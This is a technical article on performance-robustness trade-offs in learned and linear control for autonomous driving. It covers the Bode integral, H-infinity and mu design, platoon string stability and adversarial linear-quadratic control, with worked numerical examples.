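# Performance-robustness trade-offs in learned control policies for autonomous driving

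## What the trade-off is and what would make it a theorem

A controller is a rule that turns measurements into commands, such as the software that steers a self-driving car. Control engineers have long known that a controller tuned to do best under expected conditions often does badly when conditions change, and that one tuned for bad conditions usually performs somewhat worse in ordinary ones. This is the performance-robustness trade-off. Researchers have proved several versions of it for linear systems, whose response scales in proportion to the input. Driving software now also uses neural networks that learn to drive by trial and error, mostly in simulation, and the researchers who train them often report the same trade-off. Whether the proofs explain those reports depends on which of at least three claims "trade-off" refers to.

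### The driving control loop

Engineers call the system under control the plant. Here the plant is the car with its tyres and actuators, together with its surroundings. The simplest driving task is to follow a path, and Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*, set out the standard model of it. The lateral error $e_y$ is the car's sideways distance from the nearest point of the path. The heading error $e_\psi$ is the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the path at that point. A controller takes in these errors and the speed, sends a steering command, and does the same again a fraction of a second later. At small angles the errors change as

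$$\dot e_y = v_y + V_x e_\psi, \qquad \dot e_\psi = r - V_x \kappa,$$

where $V_x$ is the forward speed, $v_y$ the sideways speed, $r$ the rate at which the car turns and $\kappa$ the curvature of the path.

The steering angle does not appear in these equations. It acts through the tyres, which produce a sideways force roughly proportional to the angle between where they point and where they travel. If the constant of proportionality, called the cornering stiffness, drops, the same steering command turns the car less. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), which describes the transfer of a driving policy from simulation to a real car, derives a bound on how far the car drifts sideways when the curvature it drives differs slightly from the curvature commanded. The bound grows with the square of the speed and the square of the time over which the error builds up, which is one reason the system sends 20 commands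 a second and was capped at 15 km/h in the first tests. A controller tuned at one speed on one set of tyres is therefore fitted to dynamics that will often differ slightly from the car's actual dynamics.

### Learned policies and what they observe

A policy is the learned counterpart of a controller. It is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the car observes to steering and acceleration. In reinforcement learning, the policy drives, a reward function scores each step (for progress, say, or for avoiding a collision), and an algorithm adjusts the network to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual formal setting, the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities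 of the next state given the current state and action. Control theorists minimise a cost instead of maximising a return, but changing the sign turns one into the other.

A Markov decision process assumes that the policy receives the full state. Driving is usually only partially observable, meaning that one observation does not contain everything the policy needs. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) illustrates this with the video game Pong, where a single screen shows the ball's position but not its velocity. A single camera image likewise leaves out the car's speed, and road friction may show only in how the car responds to steering and braking.

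Frame stacking deals with this by giving the policy a fixed number of recent observations at once, usually four for Atari games. A recurrent policy takes one observation at a time and updates an internal state at each step, often with an LSTM (long short-term memory) network. This state can in principle retain information too old to be in a stack, though what it retains in practice depends on training. Hausknecht and Stone found no systematic advantage for recurrence in learning the games, but after training with all frames visible, the recurrent network lost less of its score when some frames were blanked out at test time. Researchers in Delft have also compared the two designs, and their work belongs with the later experiments on memory.

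Two training methods aim at robustness directly. Domain randomization means training in simulation while varying physical parameters such as friction, mass or delay. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this as drawing one set of parameters at the start of each episode, hiding it from the policy, and seeking the policy with the best average return over the draws. The best policy generally depends on the episode's history, because it contains clues about the hidden parameters. Adversarial training replaces the random draw with an opponent that chooses harmful disturbances within a set limit. People call policies trained by either method "robust", although domain randomization targets average performance and adversarial training targets something close to worst-case performance.

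### Robust to what?

Nominal performance is the cost or return a policy achieves under the conditions it was designed or trained for. Robustness is how well stability or performance holds when the plant, the disturbances or the observations depart from those conditions, within a stated set of departures. The term is meaningless without that set, because a policy that tolerates lower friction may not tolerate actuator lag, noisier sensors or driver behavior that the simulator never produced.

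Even two attacks on the same sensors can lead to different conclusions about a policy's robustness. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested driving policies against small perturbations computed from each policy's gradients and, separately, against an adversary that coordinates its attack over many steps. One policy's actions barely changed in the first test, but it performed poorly in the second.

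Linear control has the same ambiguity in a simpler form. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines three costs for the same control loop. The nominal cost is the average under random noise. The robust cost is the worst case under a disturbance of limited average power, without random noise. The adversarial cost combines random noise with a worst-case disturbance. The classical LQG controller, which is optimal for a linear system with quadratic cost and noisy partial measurements, minimises the nominal cost, and an H-infinity controller minimises the robust cost. In all three costs, the noise and disturbances act on a system whose equations stay the same. A wet road changes the equations themselves, so good performance under these disturbances does not by itself establish how the controller will behave on a wet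 road.

### Three claims under one name

Write $J(\pi, P)$ for the cost of policy $\pi$ on plant $P$. Let $P_0$ be the nominal plant, $\mathcal U$ the stated set of plants (including $P_0$) and $\Pi$ the class of policies on offer. Suppose that $\pi_N$ has the lowest nominal cost in the class and $\pi_R$ the lowest worst-case cost. Then

$$J(\pi_R, P_0) \ge J(\pi_N, P_0) \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{P \in \mathcal U} J(\pi_N, P) \ge \max_{P \in \mathcal U} J(\pi_R, P).$$

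This is the trade-off at the optimum, and it follows from the definitions alone. If $\pi_R$ had a lower nominal cost than $\pi_N$, then $\pi_N$ would not be the nominal optimum, and the same argument with the roles swapped gives the second inequality. The argument doesn't require linearity, and it also applies to neural networks and to policies with memory. But it establishes very little, since both inequalities may be equalities. They are strict exactly when no single policy in the class minimises both objectives. If one does, an engineer can use it without giving up anything on either objective.

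Policies that tie in the worst case can still differ in nominal performance. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-state example in which the worst-case return is zero for every policy, so every policy is optimal in the worst case. Yet one policy does better than all the others whenever conditions are less than fully hostile. An engineer who picked one of the others would lose nominal performance without gaining any robustness, which is an avoidable mistake rather than a trade-off.

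A hard limit is a bound that no controller in a stated class can beat, however it was designed or trained. Such bounds take work to prove because they must hold for every controller in the class, good or bad. The best-known examples for linear loops come from the Bode integral and the structured singular value, which the next section covers. Unlike the trade-off at the optimum, a hard limit applies to a trained policy whether training went well or badly, provided the policy belongs to the class and the plant meets the assumptions.

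The trade-off is an empirical finding that, among policies people have trained, the more robust ones scored lower under nominal conditions. In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025) trained policies for a scaled-down race car with different amounts of domain randomization and ran each for 20 laps. As they randomized friction more widely, lap times tended to rise and the car strayed less beyond the track limits. They describe this as a general trade-off between performance and resilience, but their explanation is narrower. The policy had no recurrent memory or action history, so it could not work out which version of the car it was driving and had to drive cautiously enough for all of them. If this explanation is right, the pattern is specific to memoryless policies, and a policy with memory might avoid some of the trade-off.

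### A dry road and a wet one

A toy example shows how the claims differ. Suppose a car's only adjustable parameter is its steering gain $k$. The cost is $(k-1)^2$ on a dry road and $(k-2)^2$ on a wet one, so the best gains are 1 and 2. The dry road is the nominal condition, and the stated set contains both roads.

| Policy | Cost on the dry road | Cost on the wet road |
|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$, the nominal optimum | 0 | 1 |
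| $k = 1.5$, the worst-case optimum | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $k = 0.4$, a poor result of training | 0.36 | 2.56 |
| $k = 1.2$, a better result of training | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| $k = 1$ when dry, $k = 2$ when wet | 0 | 0 |

Among fixed gains, the trade-off at the optimum is strict. The nominal (dry-road) cost is minimised only at a gain of 1 and the worst-case cost only at 1.5, so no fixed gain minimises both. Moving from 1 to 1.5 raises the nominal cost by 0.25 and lowers the worst-case cost from 1 to 0.25.

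These numbers depend on the stated set. If the set also includes an icy road whose best gain is 4, the worst-case choice moves to 2.5, and its cost on the dry road is 2.25. Minimizing the average cost gives a different gain. If nine in ten training episodes take place on the dry road and one in ten on the wet road, that gain is 1.1, and its cost on the wet road is 0.81. Domain randomization can therefore work exactly as intended and still produce a policy whose worst-case cost is well above the lowest achievable.

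For any fixed gain, the distances to 1 and to 2 add up to at least 1, so the square roots of the two costs do too. This limit is small but strict, and no training method can produce a fixed gain that beats it.

Suppose training stopped at $k = 0.4$. Both optimal gains have lower costs than this on both roads, and so does 1.2, which is not optimal for either road. Further training could therefore reduce the dry-road and wet-road costs together. The trade-off at the optimum does not cover this case because it compares only the two optimal gains.

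Trained driving policies are probably more like 0.4 than like 1 or 1.5. Training runs on a finite budget, can settle in a local optimum, and often maximises a reward that differs from the final test score, so one policy can beat another on both performance and robustness. *V-Max* (2025), a framework for training driving policies on recorded traffic, compared a reinforcement-learning policy with one trained to imitate recorded driving. The reinforcement-learning policy had an accuracy score of 97.40 under normal conditions and 94.50 when noise disturbed the starting state. The imitation policy scored 84.64 and 35.15. A hand-written rule-based planner scored 93.50 and 91.5, so it lost fewer points to the noise than the reinforcement-learning policy but scored lower in both conditions. Measuring robustness by the size of the drop would rank the planner first and could suggest a trade-off that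 disappears when robustness is measured by the score under noise.

Czechmanowski and colleagues saw something similar within domain randomization. When they randomized all the vehicle's parameters instead of friction alone, the policies were slower overall without being safer, since they also strayed further off the track.

The last row of the table matters most for policies with memory. A policy that can tell the roads apart uses gain 1 on one and gain 2 on the other, and has zero cost on both. It can beat the limit on fixed gains because its own gain is not fixed. The trade-off at the optimum still holds, but as an equality. In general, allowing a larger class of policies never raises the best attainable nominal cost or the best attainable worst-case cost, and may lower them. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains that policies that use only the current state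 are a subset of those that also use the time, which are a subset of those that use the whole history. A trade-off proved for one of these classes therefore need not hold in a larger one.

Telling the roads apart usually adds some cost. If the car has to drive the first tenth of the trip at $k = 1.5$ before the policy can identify the surface, the average cost is 0.025 on either road, which is small but no longer zero. If the surface keeps changing, the policy may identify a road that the car has already left. Some conditions are also harder to identify than others. In simulated control tasks, *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (2022) reports larger errors in estimating an obstacle's size than a velocity. None of its baselines, whether they estimated the conditions or trained for the worst of them, had the best worst-case return in every setting, but a method that combined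 the two approaches did consistently well.

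## Proven limits for linear controllers, from the Bode integral to the structured singular value

In the toy example, the limit came from using one steering gain on two roads, and it did not apply to a policy that could tell the roads apart. The limits on linear feedback loops are more general and hold for every linear controller whose settings stay fixed over time, no matter how much memory its internal state provides. The proofs do not cover a controller that adjusts its own gains as it learns about the road, because it is no longer a linear controller with fixed settings.

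### Sensitivity and complementary sensitivity

Take a car that has to hold its position in a lane. Let $r$ be the desired sideways position, $y$ the actual one, $n$ the sensor's error, and $d$ the displacement that gusts and road camber would cause if nothing corrected the steering. The controller $K$ acts on the measured error $r - y - n$, and the plant $G$ turns its commands into sideways motion. In a linear loop, an input that oscillates at some frequency $\omega$ produces an output at the same frequency, so a single complex number describes what each component does to the size and timing of the oscillation. The product $L = GK$ is the loop gain. Solving the loop for $y$ gives

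$$y = S\,d + T\,(r - n), \qquad S = \frac{1}{1+L}, \qquad T = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

$S$ is the sensitivity function and $T$ is the complementary sensitivity function. Adding the two fractions gives $S + T = 1$ at every frequency, for any controller.

If $|S| = 0.1$ at some frequency, gusts at that frequency push the car a tenth as far as they would without feedback. $T$ is the factor by which the car follows both its reference and its own sensor errors. When $S$ is close to 0, $T$ is close to 1, so a car that holds its line firmly against slow changes in camber will move about 10 cm sideways if its camera's estimate of the lane slowly drifts by 10 cm. $|S|$ and $|T|$ cannot both be below 1/2 at the same frequency, as Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin (1997) note in *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control*. Engineers therefore usually make $S$ small at low frequencies, where most of the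 road's curvature and camber lies, and $T$ small at high frequencies, where sensor noise matters more.

$T$ also determines how much unmodelled steering dynamics the loop can tolerate. Suppose the real plant is $G(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is a stable relative error whose size at frequency $\omega$ is at most $W(\omega)$. If the loop is stable with the nominal plant $G$, it is stable for all such plants exactly when $|T(j\omega)| < 1/W(\omega)$ at every frequency. For example, an unmodelled steering delay of 0.2 s produces a relative error of $2\sin(0.1\,\omega)$ at frequencies up to about 31 rad/s. This error is 20% at 1 rad/s and 96% at 5 rad/s, so $|T|$ has to start falling at around 5 rad/s.

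For most realistic loops, the Bode integral rules out a design in which $S$ is near 0 at low frequencies, rises to 1 at high frequencies and never exceeds 1. Nothing so far has excluded such a design, and it would be attractive because feedback would reduce some disturbances and make none worse.

### The Bode integral

Hendrik Bode derived the underlying result for feedback amplifiers in the 1940s. In the form that Seron and colleagues prove for control loops, it is

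$$\int_0^\infty \ln |S(j\omega)|\, d\omega = \pi \sum_i \operatorname{Re}(p_i),$$

where the $p_i$ are the unstable poles of the loop gain. An unstable pole at $p$ means that, without feedback, a small deviation grows like $e^{pt}$. The theorem assumes one input and one output, a linear loop that does not change over time, a closed loop that is stable, and a loop gain that falls at least as fast as $1/\omega^2$ at high frequencies. A loop that falls only as $1/\omega$ also qualifies if it contains a time delay.

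If there are no unstable poles, the right-hand side is zero, so the area where $\ln|S|$ is negative and feedback reduces errors must equal the area where $\ln|S|$ is positive and feedback amplifies them. Control engineers call this the waterbed effect. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003) compares the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move dirt but can't get rid of it.

The proof treats $S$ as a function of a complex variable $s$. If the closed loop is stable and $L$ has no unstable poles, $\ln S(s)$ has no singularities in the right half of the complex plane, so its integral around the boundary of that half-plane is zero. The boundary consists of the imaginary axis, which corresponds to the physical frequencies, and a semicircle of very large radius $R$. On the semicircle, $\ln S$ is close to $-L$ and shrinks like $1/R^2$, while the length of the arc grows like $R$, so the arc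 contributes nothing in the limit. The integral over the frequencies must therefore be zero. Each unstable pole of $L$ is a zero of $S$, where the logarithm is singular, and going around it adds the term on the right.

The assumption about high frequencies matters. For $L = K/(s+1)$ with a positive gain $K$, which falls only as $1/\omega$, $|S|$ is below 1 at every frequency, so nothing is amplified. The loop gain of a steered car falls faster, because steering produces a sideways acceleration, which must be integrated twice to give position. Actuator lag makes it fall faster still.

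A more serious objection is that the integral runs over infinitely many frequencies, so a designer could in principle spread the amplification so thinly over a huge range that $|S|$ never rose noticeably above 1. Stein replies that this would require the loop gain to follow a precise curve across that whole range. Unmodelled dynamics, sampling and power limits prevent physical loops from doing this beyond the available bandwidth, which he defines as the frequency range over which the relative error in the model stays well below 1. This bandwidth is a property of the hardware, and a better design method does not increase it.

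### A loop with 5 rad/s of usable bandwidth

Suppose a stable steering loop has 5 rad/s of usable bandwidth, roughly what the 0.2 s delay above would allow. The designer wants to cut errors tenfold up to some frequency $\omega_1$. As a simplification, let $|S|$ be 0.1 up to $\omega_1$, a constant $M$ from there to 5 rad/s, and 1 beyond. The Bode integral then gives

$$\omega_1 \ln 0.1 + (5 - \omega_1)\ln M = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M = 10^{\,\omega_1/(5-\omega_1)}.$$

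A flat peak is the best case, since any other way of distributing the same area has a higher maximum.

| Errors cut tenfold up to | Peak amplification $M$ | Closest distance from $L$ to $-1$ | Phase margin this distance guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rad/s | 1.8 | 0.56 | 33° |
| 2 rad/s | 4.6 | 0.22 | 12° |
| 3 rad/s | 32 | 0.03 | 2° |

With a peak of 1.8, a gust component at 3 rad/s (about one sway every two seconds) moves the car 1.8 times as far as it would if the controller did nothing. The other columns show the effect on robustness. Since $1/S = 1 + L$, a large $|S|$ means that $L$ is close to $-1$, where the loop is on the edge of instability. In the 2 rad/s design, a change of 0.22 in the loop gain at the peak frequency is enough to reach that point. Reducing errors further at low frequencies therefore worsens performance at middle frequencies and lowers tolerance for modelling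 errors. Doubling the usable bandwidth to 10 rad/s would bring the peak for the 2 rad/s design back to 1.8, because for a stable plant the peak depends on the two frequencies only through their ratio.

These peaks are estimates, since they assume that feedback has no effect beyond 5 rad/s. Seron and colleagues derive a strict limit by bounding the area beyond the edge of the bandwidth, $\omega_c$. If $|L|$ is at most $\delta$ at $\omega_c$, with $\delta$ below 1/2, and falls at least as fast as $1/\omega^2$ from there, that area is at most $\tfrac{3}{2}\,\delta\,\omega_c$ in absolute value. With $\delta = 0.1$, the peaks must be at least 1.5 and 3.6, compared with the estimates of 1.8 and 4.6. With $\delta = 0.45$, the bound for the 1 rad/s design is vacuous. The strict limit therefore depends a good deal on how quickly the loop gain falls off.

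### What instability adds

Unstable poles raise the required peak. In the same flat-peak calculation, an unstable pole at 1 rad/s raises the peak for the 1 rad/s design from 1.8 to 3.9. Stabilizing the plant without reducing errors still requires a peak of at least $e^{\pi/5} \approx 1.9$. Ordinary cars are usually stable in yaw, but a car that oversteers can become unstable above a certain speed, which raises the required peak.

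Stein's main example is the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings. At some subsonic speeds it had an unstable pole at about 6 rad/s. Its sensors and actuators were reasonably fast, but fuselage bending and the computers' sampling rate limited the available bandwidth to about 40 rad/s. For good performance up to 3 rad/s, the integral gives a smallest possible peak of about 1.75. A realizable version of that design had a phase margin of 35°, while the military specification required 45°. Several teams used automated design tools, but none found an acceptable controller. They agreed only late that the hardware was the obstacle, although a short calculation would have shown this at the start. The aircraft flew because it was exempted from the specification. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole.

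Actuator limits make things worse in a way that linear theory doesn't capture. In a simulation of the X-29 design, small commands produced a stable response with about 100% overshoot. Larger commands drove the control surfaces to their maximum rate, and commands slightly larger than that made the aircraft diverge. Stein suggests treating a rate limit as a loss of available bandwidth for large signals. A steering actuator also has a maximum rate, so an emergency swerve may leave the controller with less usable bandwidth than gentle lane keeping does.

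Some plants initially respond in the wrong direction. A vehicle that steers with its rear wheels, like a forklift, first shifts sideways away from the turn. In the mathematics this shows up as a zero of $L$ in the right half-plane, and it leads to a stricter limit. Freudenberg and Looze (1985), in *Right half plane poles and zeros and design tradeoffs in feedback systems*, expressed the limits from such zeros and from unstable poles directly in terms of $S$ and $T$. For a stable plant with one real zero at $q$, the version in Seron and colleagues' book is

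$$\max_\omega |S(j\omega)| \ \ge\ \left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{\Theta/(\pi-\Theta)}, \qquad \Theta = 2\arctan\frac{\omega_1}{q},$$

where $\alpha$ is the level to which the controller reduces errors up to $\omega_1$. Cutting errors tenfold up to a fifth of $q$ requires a peak of at least 1.4, and cutting them tenfold all the way up to $q$ requires at least 10. This bound needs no assumption about usable bandwidth. With such a zero, the amplification can't be spread thinly even in principle.

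### H-infinity design and the small-gain theorem

The Bode integral limits what any design can achieve, but it does not produce a controller. LQG design produces a controller with optimal average performance but no guaranteed stability margin, as an example by John Doyle, discussed later, shows. H-infinity design includes robustness in the objective.

The H-infinity norm of a stable system is the largest factor by which it can amplify an input signal, where the size of a signal is the square root of its energy. For one input and one output, this is the highest point of the magnitude curve over all frequencies. The designer chooses a weight $W_S$ that is large where errors must be small and a weight $W_T$ that is large where the model is poor, and then looks for the controller that minimises

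$$\gamma = \max_\omega \sqrt{|W_S S|^2 + |W_T T|^2}.$$

If the smallest $\gamma$ is below 1, the design meets both specifications. The Bode integral still constrains the optimisation. If the weights require a tenfold reduction up to 2 rad/s, a bandwidth of at most 5 rad/s and a peak below 2, the smallest $\gamma$ will probably be above 1, and the designer will have to relax at least one of these requirements.

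The small-gain theorem connects $T$ to robustness. A loop of two stable systems is stable if the product of their H-infinity norms is below 1, because a signal that travels once around the loop returns with less energy than it started with. For the uncertain steering plant, one system is the model error $\Delta$ and the other is everything $\Delta$ connects to, which simplifies algebraically to $-T$. The loop is therefore stable if $|T|\,W < 1$ at every frequency, which is the condition given earlier.

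The theorem ignores phase, so it covers any model error of the stated size, including errors that no real car has. When the test fails, some plant in the set destabilises the loop, but the loop may still be stable on the actual car. The test is even more conservative when it treats several separate uncertainties, such as tyre grip and actuator lag, as a single block in which each can interact with every other.

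### Why robust stability and good nominal performance are not enough

A car can meet its performance specification under nominal conditions and remain stable on every road in the uncertainty set, yet miss the specification on some of those roads. Suppose that at some frequency the loop gain is 1.5 and the specification is $|S| \le 0.5$. Then $S = 0.4$ and $T = 0.6$, so nominal performance is acceptable. If the steering can lose up to half its effect, perhaps because the road is wet, the robust stability test at this frequency gives $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$, well below 1. Assume the loop also passes the test at all other frequencies, so it is robustly stable. When the steering loses half its effect, the loop gain falls to 0.75 and $S$ rises to $1/1.75 = 0.57$, which violates the specification.

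In general, a relative error $\Delta$ turns the sensitivity into $S/(1 + \Delta T)$. Let $W_S$ be the inverse of the allowed $|S|$ and $W_T$ the largest relative error. Taking the worst $\Delta$ gives the condition for robust performance, meaning that the loop is stable and meets its specification for every plant in the set:

$$|W_S S| + |W_T T| < 1 \quad\text{at every frequency.}$$

Nominal performance requires only that $|W_S S|$ is below 1, and robust stability requires only that $|W_T T|$ is below 1. The example meets both conditions, with values of 0.8 and 0.3, but fails robust performance because that requires their sum, here 1.1, to be below 1. If both values were 0.8, the worst-case error would be four times the allowed one. With several inputs and outputs, there is generally no formula this simple, and the gap between meeting the two separate conditions and achieving robust performance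 can be much larger.

### The structured singular value

The structured singular value, or mu, handles the general case. Collect all the uncertain elements in a block-diagonal matrix $\Delta$, and let $M$ be the matrix that describes the rest of the closed loop as seen from those elements, at one frequency. Then

$$\mu(M) = \frac{1}{\min\{\bar\sigma(\Delta) : \Delta \text{ has the stated structure and } \det(I - M\Delta) = 0\}},$$

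where $\bar\sigma$ is the largest singular value, a measure of a matrix's size. If no $\Delta$ of that structure makes the determinant zero, mu is 0. The determinant reaches zero when the uncertainty is just large enough to bring the loop to the edge of instability. A mu of 2 therefore means that an uncertainty of size 1/2 can destabilise the loop, and a mu below 1 at all frequencies means that no uncertainty of size up to 1 can.

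To include performance, engineers add a fictitious uncertainty that feeds the weighted error back in as a disturbance. By the small-gain argument, the loop is stable for every such block of size up to 1 exactly when the gain from disturbance to weighted error is below 1. Robust performance thus becomes a question about robust stability with one extra block. For the wet-road example,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -W_T T & -W_T T \\ W_S S & W_S S \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.3 & -0.3 \\ 0.8 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

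With one number per block, the determinant is $1 + 0.3\,\delta_1 - 0.8\,\delta_2$. It first reaches zero at $\delta_1 = -1/1.1$ and $\delta_2 = 1/1.1$, so mu is 1.1, the same as the sum above. This means the design just passes if the steering loses at most 45% of its effect instead of 50% and the allowed $|S|$ rises from 0.5 to 0.55.

The largest singular value of $M$, 1.21, ignores the structure and overestimates mu because it allows for uncertainties that mix the tyre error with the fictitious performance block, and no such uncertainty exists. Rescaling the signals removes most of this overestimate. Multiplying the first row of $M$ by a number $D$ and dividing the first column by $D$ leaves mu unchanged but changes the largest singular value. At $D = 1.63$ the singular value drops to 1.1, which here equals mu. With more blocks, the best scaling still gives an upper bound on mu, but not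 always its exact value.

*Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Keivan, Havens and colleagues, 2021) explains that engineers work with this upper bound because verifying robust performance exactly is in general a hard non-convex problem, even for a fixed controller. The usual design method is D-K iteration, which finds the best H-infinity controller $K$ for the plant under a fixed scaling $D$, then finds the best $D$ for that $K$, and repeats. Each step is convex and therefore tractable, but the iteration may not find the best pair.

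The same paper carries out both steps without a model of the plant. An adversarial reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the controller from simulated runs, and small trial changes to the scaling $D$ show which way to adjust it. On two masses joined by a spring, with 25% uncertainty in each input, the result came within 2% of the value from ordinary D-K iteration. The computation took about 25 minutes on a laptop, much longer than the model-based method. The controller was linear and had access to the full state, so this is evidence that adversarial training can approximate a mu design in a simple case, but it has little bearing on neural networks that drive from camera images.

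These results differ as limits on learned policies. $S + T = 1$ and the Bode integral are hard limits for any controller in their class, however it was found. The minimum $\gamma$ in an H-infinity problem is also a hard limit, but only for the chosen weights and for linear controllers. The small-gain theorem and the mu test instead certify one given controller. D-K iteration is a design method, and if it fails to bring mu below 1, a better controller may still exist. Keivan and colleagues note that in their setting, with the full state measured and constant scalings, an engineer who knows the model can avoid this problem by solving for $D$ and $K$ together as one convex program.

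### Error amplification in a platoon

On a highway, the corresponding limit on $T$ has a visible consequence. Picture a line of automated cars, each using radar to stay a constant distance behind the car in front. Seiler, Pant and Hedrick (2004), in *Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings*, assume that all the cars have the same linear dynamics and the same linear controller, and that each controller uses only the spacing error to its predecessor. With no other disturbances, the spacing error of each following car is then

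$$E_i = T\,E_{i-1}.$$

An error passes down the line and gets multiplied by $T$ at each car. For errors to shrink, $|T|$ has to be below 1. But a car's position is two integrations away from its acceleration, so $T = 1$ at zero frequency, and a counterpart of the Bode integral applies:

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|T(j\omega)|\,\frac{d\omega}{\omega^2} \ge 0.$$

At high frequencies $|T|$ goes to zero, which contributes negatively to the integral, so $|T|$ must exceed 1 at some other frequency. Earlier work had shown this amplification for particular controllers, and this proof extends the result to every linear controller.

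In the paper's example, $|T|$ peaks at 1.21 at a frequency of 0.93 rad/s. This amplification is harmless for one car, but an oscillation at that frequency is 6.7 times as large after ten further cars. When the leader of a simulated six-car platoon accelerated from rest to 20 m/s, the cars at the back had the largest spacing errors. The paper also proves that the worst-case gain from disturbances to spacing errors grows without bound as the platoon gets longer. This remains true if each car reacts equally to the cars ahead and behind and the controller has no integral action.

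The limit depends on what each car can measure. If the leader broadcasts its position and the controllers weight that position equally with the spacing to the car in front, the factor per car is $T/2$. In the example, this factor peaks at 0.605, so errors shrink along the line.

A time-headway rule avoids the limit without any communication. Each car leaves a gap that grows with its own speed $v$, by an amount $hv$, where $h$ is the headway in seconds. *Robust String Stability and Safety of CTH Predictor Feedback CACC* uses this rule in its definition of string stability, under which no car's spacing error may be larger overall than that of the car ahead. Suppose an engineer adapts the controller so that the loop gain stays the same as before. The factor from one car to the next then becomes

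$$\frac{T(s)}{1 + hs}, \qquad\text{with magnitude}\qquad \frac{|T(j\omega)|}{\sqrt{1 + h^2\omega^2}}.$$

$T$ still peaks at 1.21, as the theorem requires, but $T$ alone no longer determines how errors pass along the platoon. For the example controller, the new factor stays at or below 1 at every frequency when $h$ is at least $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.4 s. At 20 m/s this adds 28 m to every gap, so the stable platoon takes up much more road. Another controller might achieve stability with a shorter headway.

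## How much nominal performance robustness costs in linear-quadratic control

The Bode integral and related limits rule out certain combinations of performance and robustness, but they do not quantify how much average performance a robust controller loses relative to the nominal optimum. For linear plants with quadratic costs, Lee and colleagues bound this loss from above and below, and for a plant with a single state it can be calculated exactly.

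### The adversarial control problem

The plant is

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t + \delta_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the command, $w_t$ random noise and $\delta_t$ a disturbance chosen by an opponent who knows everything that has happened so far. Each step costs $c_t = x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$, and the controller's cost is the average over a long run. The nominal cost includes only the noise, the robust cost only the opponent, and the adversarial cost both.

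A cap on the opponent's average power is awkward to optimise against directly. Lee and colleagues therefore first replace it with a price. The opponent may push as hard as it likes, but pays $\gamma^2 \|\delta_t\|^2$ at each step:

$$\min_K \ \limsup_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(c_t - \gamma^2 \|\delta_t\|^2\big)\Big].$$

When the penalty on the opponent's power is very high, the opponent applies little disturbance, and the best controller is close to the ordinary LQR controller. Lowering the penalty makes the controller more robust. A binary search finds the penalty at which the opponent uses exactly the permitted average power, which recovers the original problem.

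When the controller measures the full state, the problem can be solved backwards in time, as in ordinary LQR. Let $x^\top P x$ be the part of the future cost that depends on the current state. In the long run, $P$ satisfies a modified Riccati equation:

$$P = Q + A^\top M A - A^\top M B (R + B^\top M B)^{-1} B^\top M A, \qquad M = P + P(\gamma^2 I - P)^{-1} P.$$

Without an opponent, $M = P$ and this is the standard LQR equation. The opponent makes $M$ larger than $P$, because the controller has to plan for the state after the push. The resulting controller is $u_t = K x_t$ with

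$$K = -(R + B^\top M B)^{-1} B^\top M A,$$

which is the LQR formula with $M$ in place of $P$. It needs no memory, even though the opponent may use the whole history.

The solution must also satisfy $P \prec \gamma^2 I$. Otherwise the opponent can choose a disturbance that adds more to the future cost than its penalty subtracts, and the total can grow without limit. The smallest $\gamma$ that works, $\gamma_\infty$, equals the lowest H-infinity norm any controller can achieve for this loop, so the smallest workable penalty weight is the square of that norm.

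The opponent's best push is $(\gamma^2 I - P)^{-1} P$ times the state that the plant would otherwise reach. With one state, this pushes the plant further in the direction it was already going. It has the same effect as multiplying $A$, $B$ and the noise by a common factor, so this disturbance is equivalent to a particular change in the plant.

With noisy partial measurements, the equations for control and estimation become coupled. Lee and colleagues solve them by alternating between the unknowns, which works well in practice but has no proof of convergence.

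### A worked example with one state

Let $x$ be a car's sideways error, and suppose that each command shifts the car by $u$ before the next gust $w$ arrives:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t,$$

with $Q = R = 1$ and noise of variance 1. With $u = -kx$, the closed loop is $x_{t+1} = (1-k)x_t + w_t$, and the variance of $x$ settles at $1/(k(2-k))$. The nominal cost and the worst-case amplification (the H-infinity norm from disturbance to state and command together) are

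$$\frac{1+k^2}{k(2-k)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sqrt{1+k^2}}{k},$$

where the second formula holds for gains up to 1 and describes a steady push in one direction. The modified Riccati equation reduces to $k^2 + k = \gamma^2/(\gamma^2 - 1)$.

| Price $\gamma^2$ | Gain $k$ | Nominal cost | Worst-case amplification | Opponent's average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (LQR) | 0.618 | 1.618 | 1.902 | 0 |
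| 10 | 0.667 | 1.625 | 1.803 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.758 | 1.673 | 1.655 | 0.76 |
| 2 (the limit) | 1 | 2.000 | 1.414 | unbounded |

The nominal cost rises faster as the controller becomes more robust. Raising the gain from 0.618 to 0.758 lowers the amplification by 0.247 and adds 0.055 to the nominal cost. Raising it from 0.758 to 1 lowers the amplification by about the same amount, 0.241, but adds 0.327 to the nominal cost, about six times as much.

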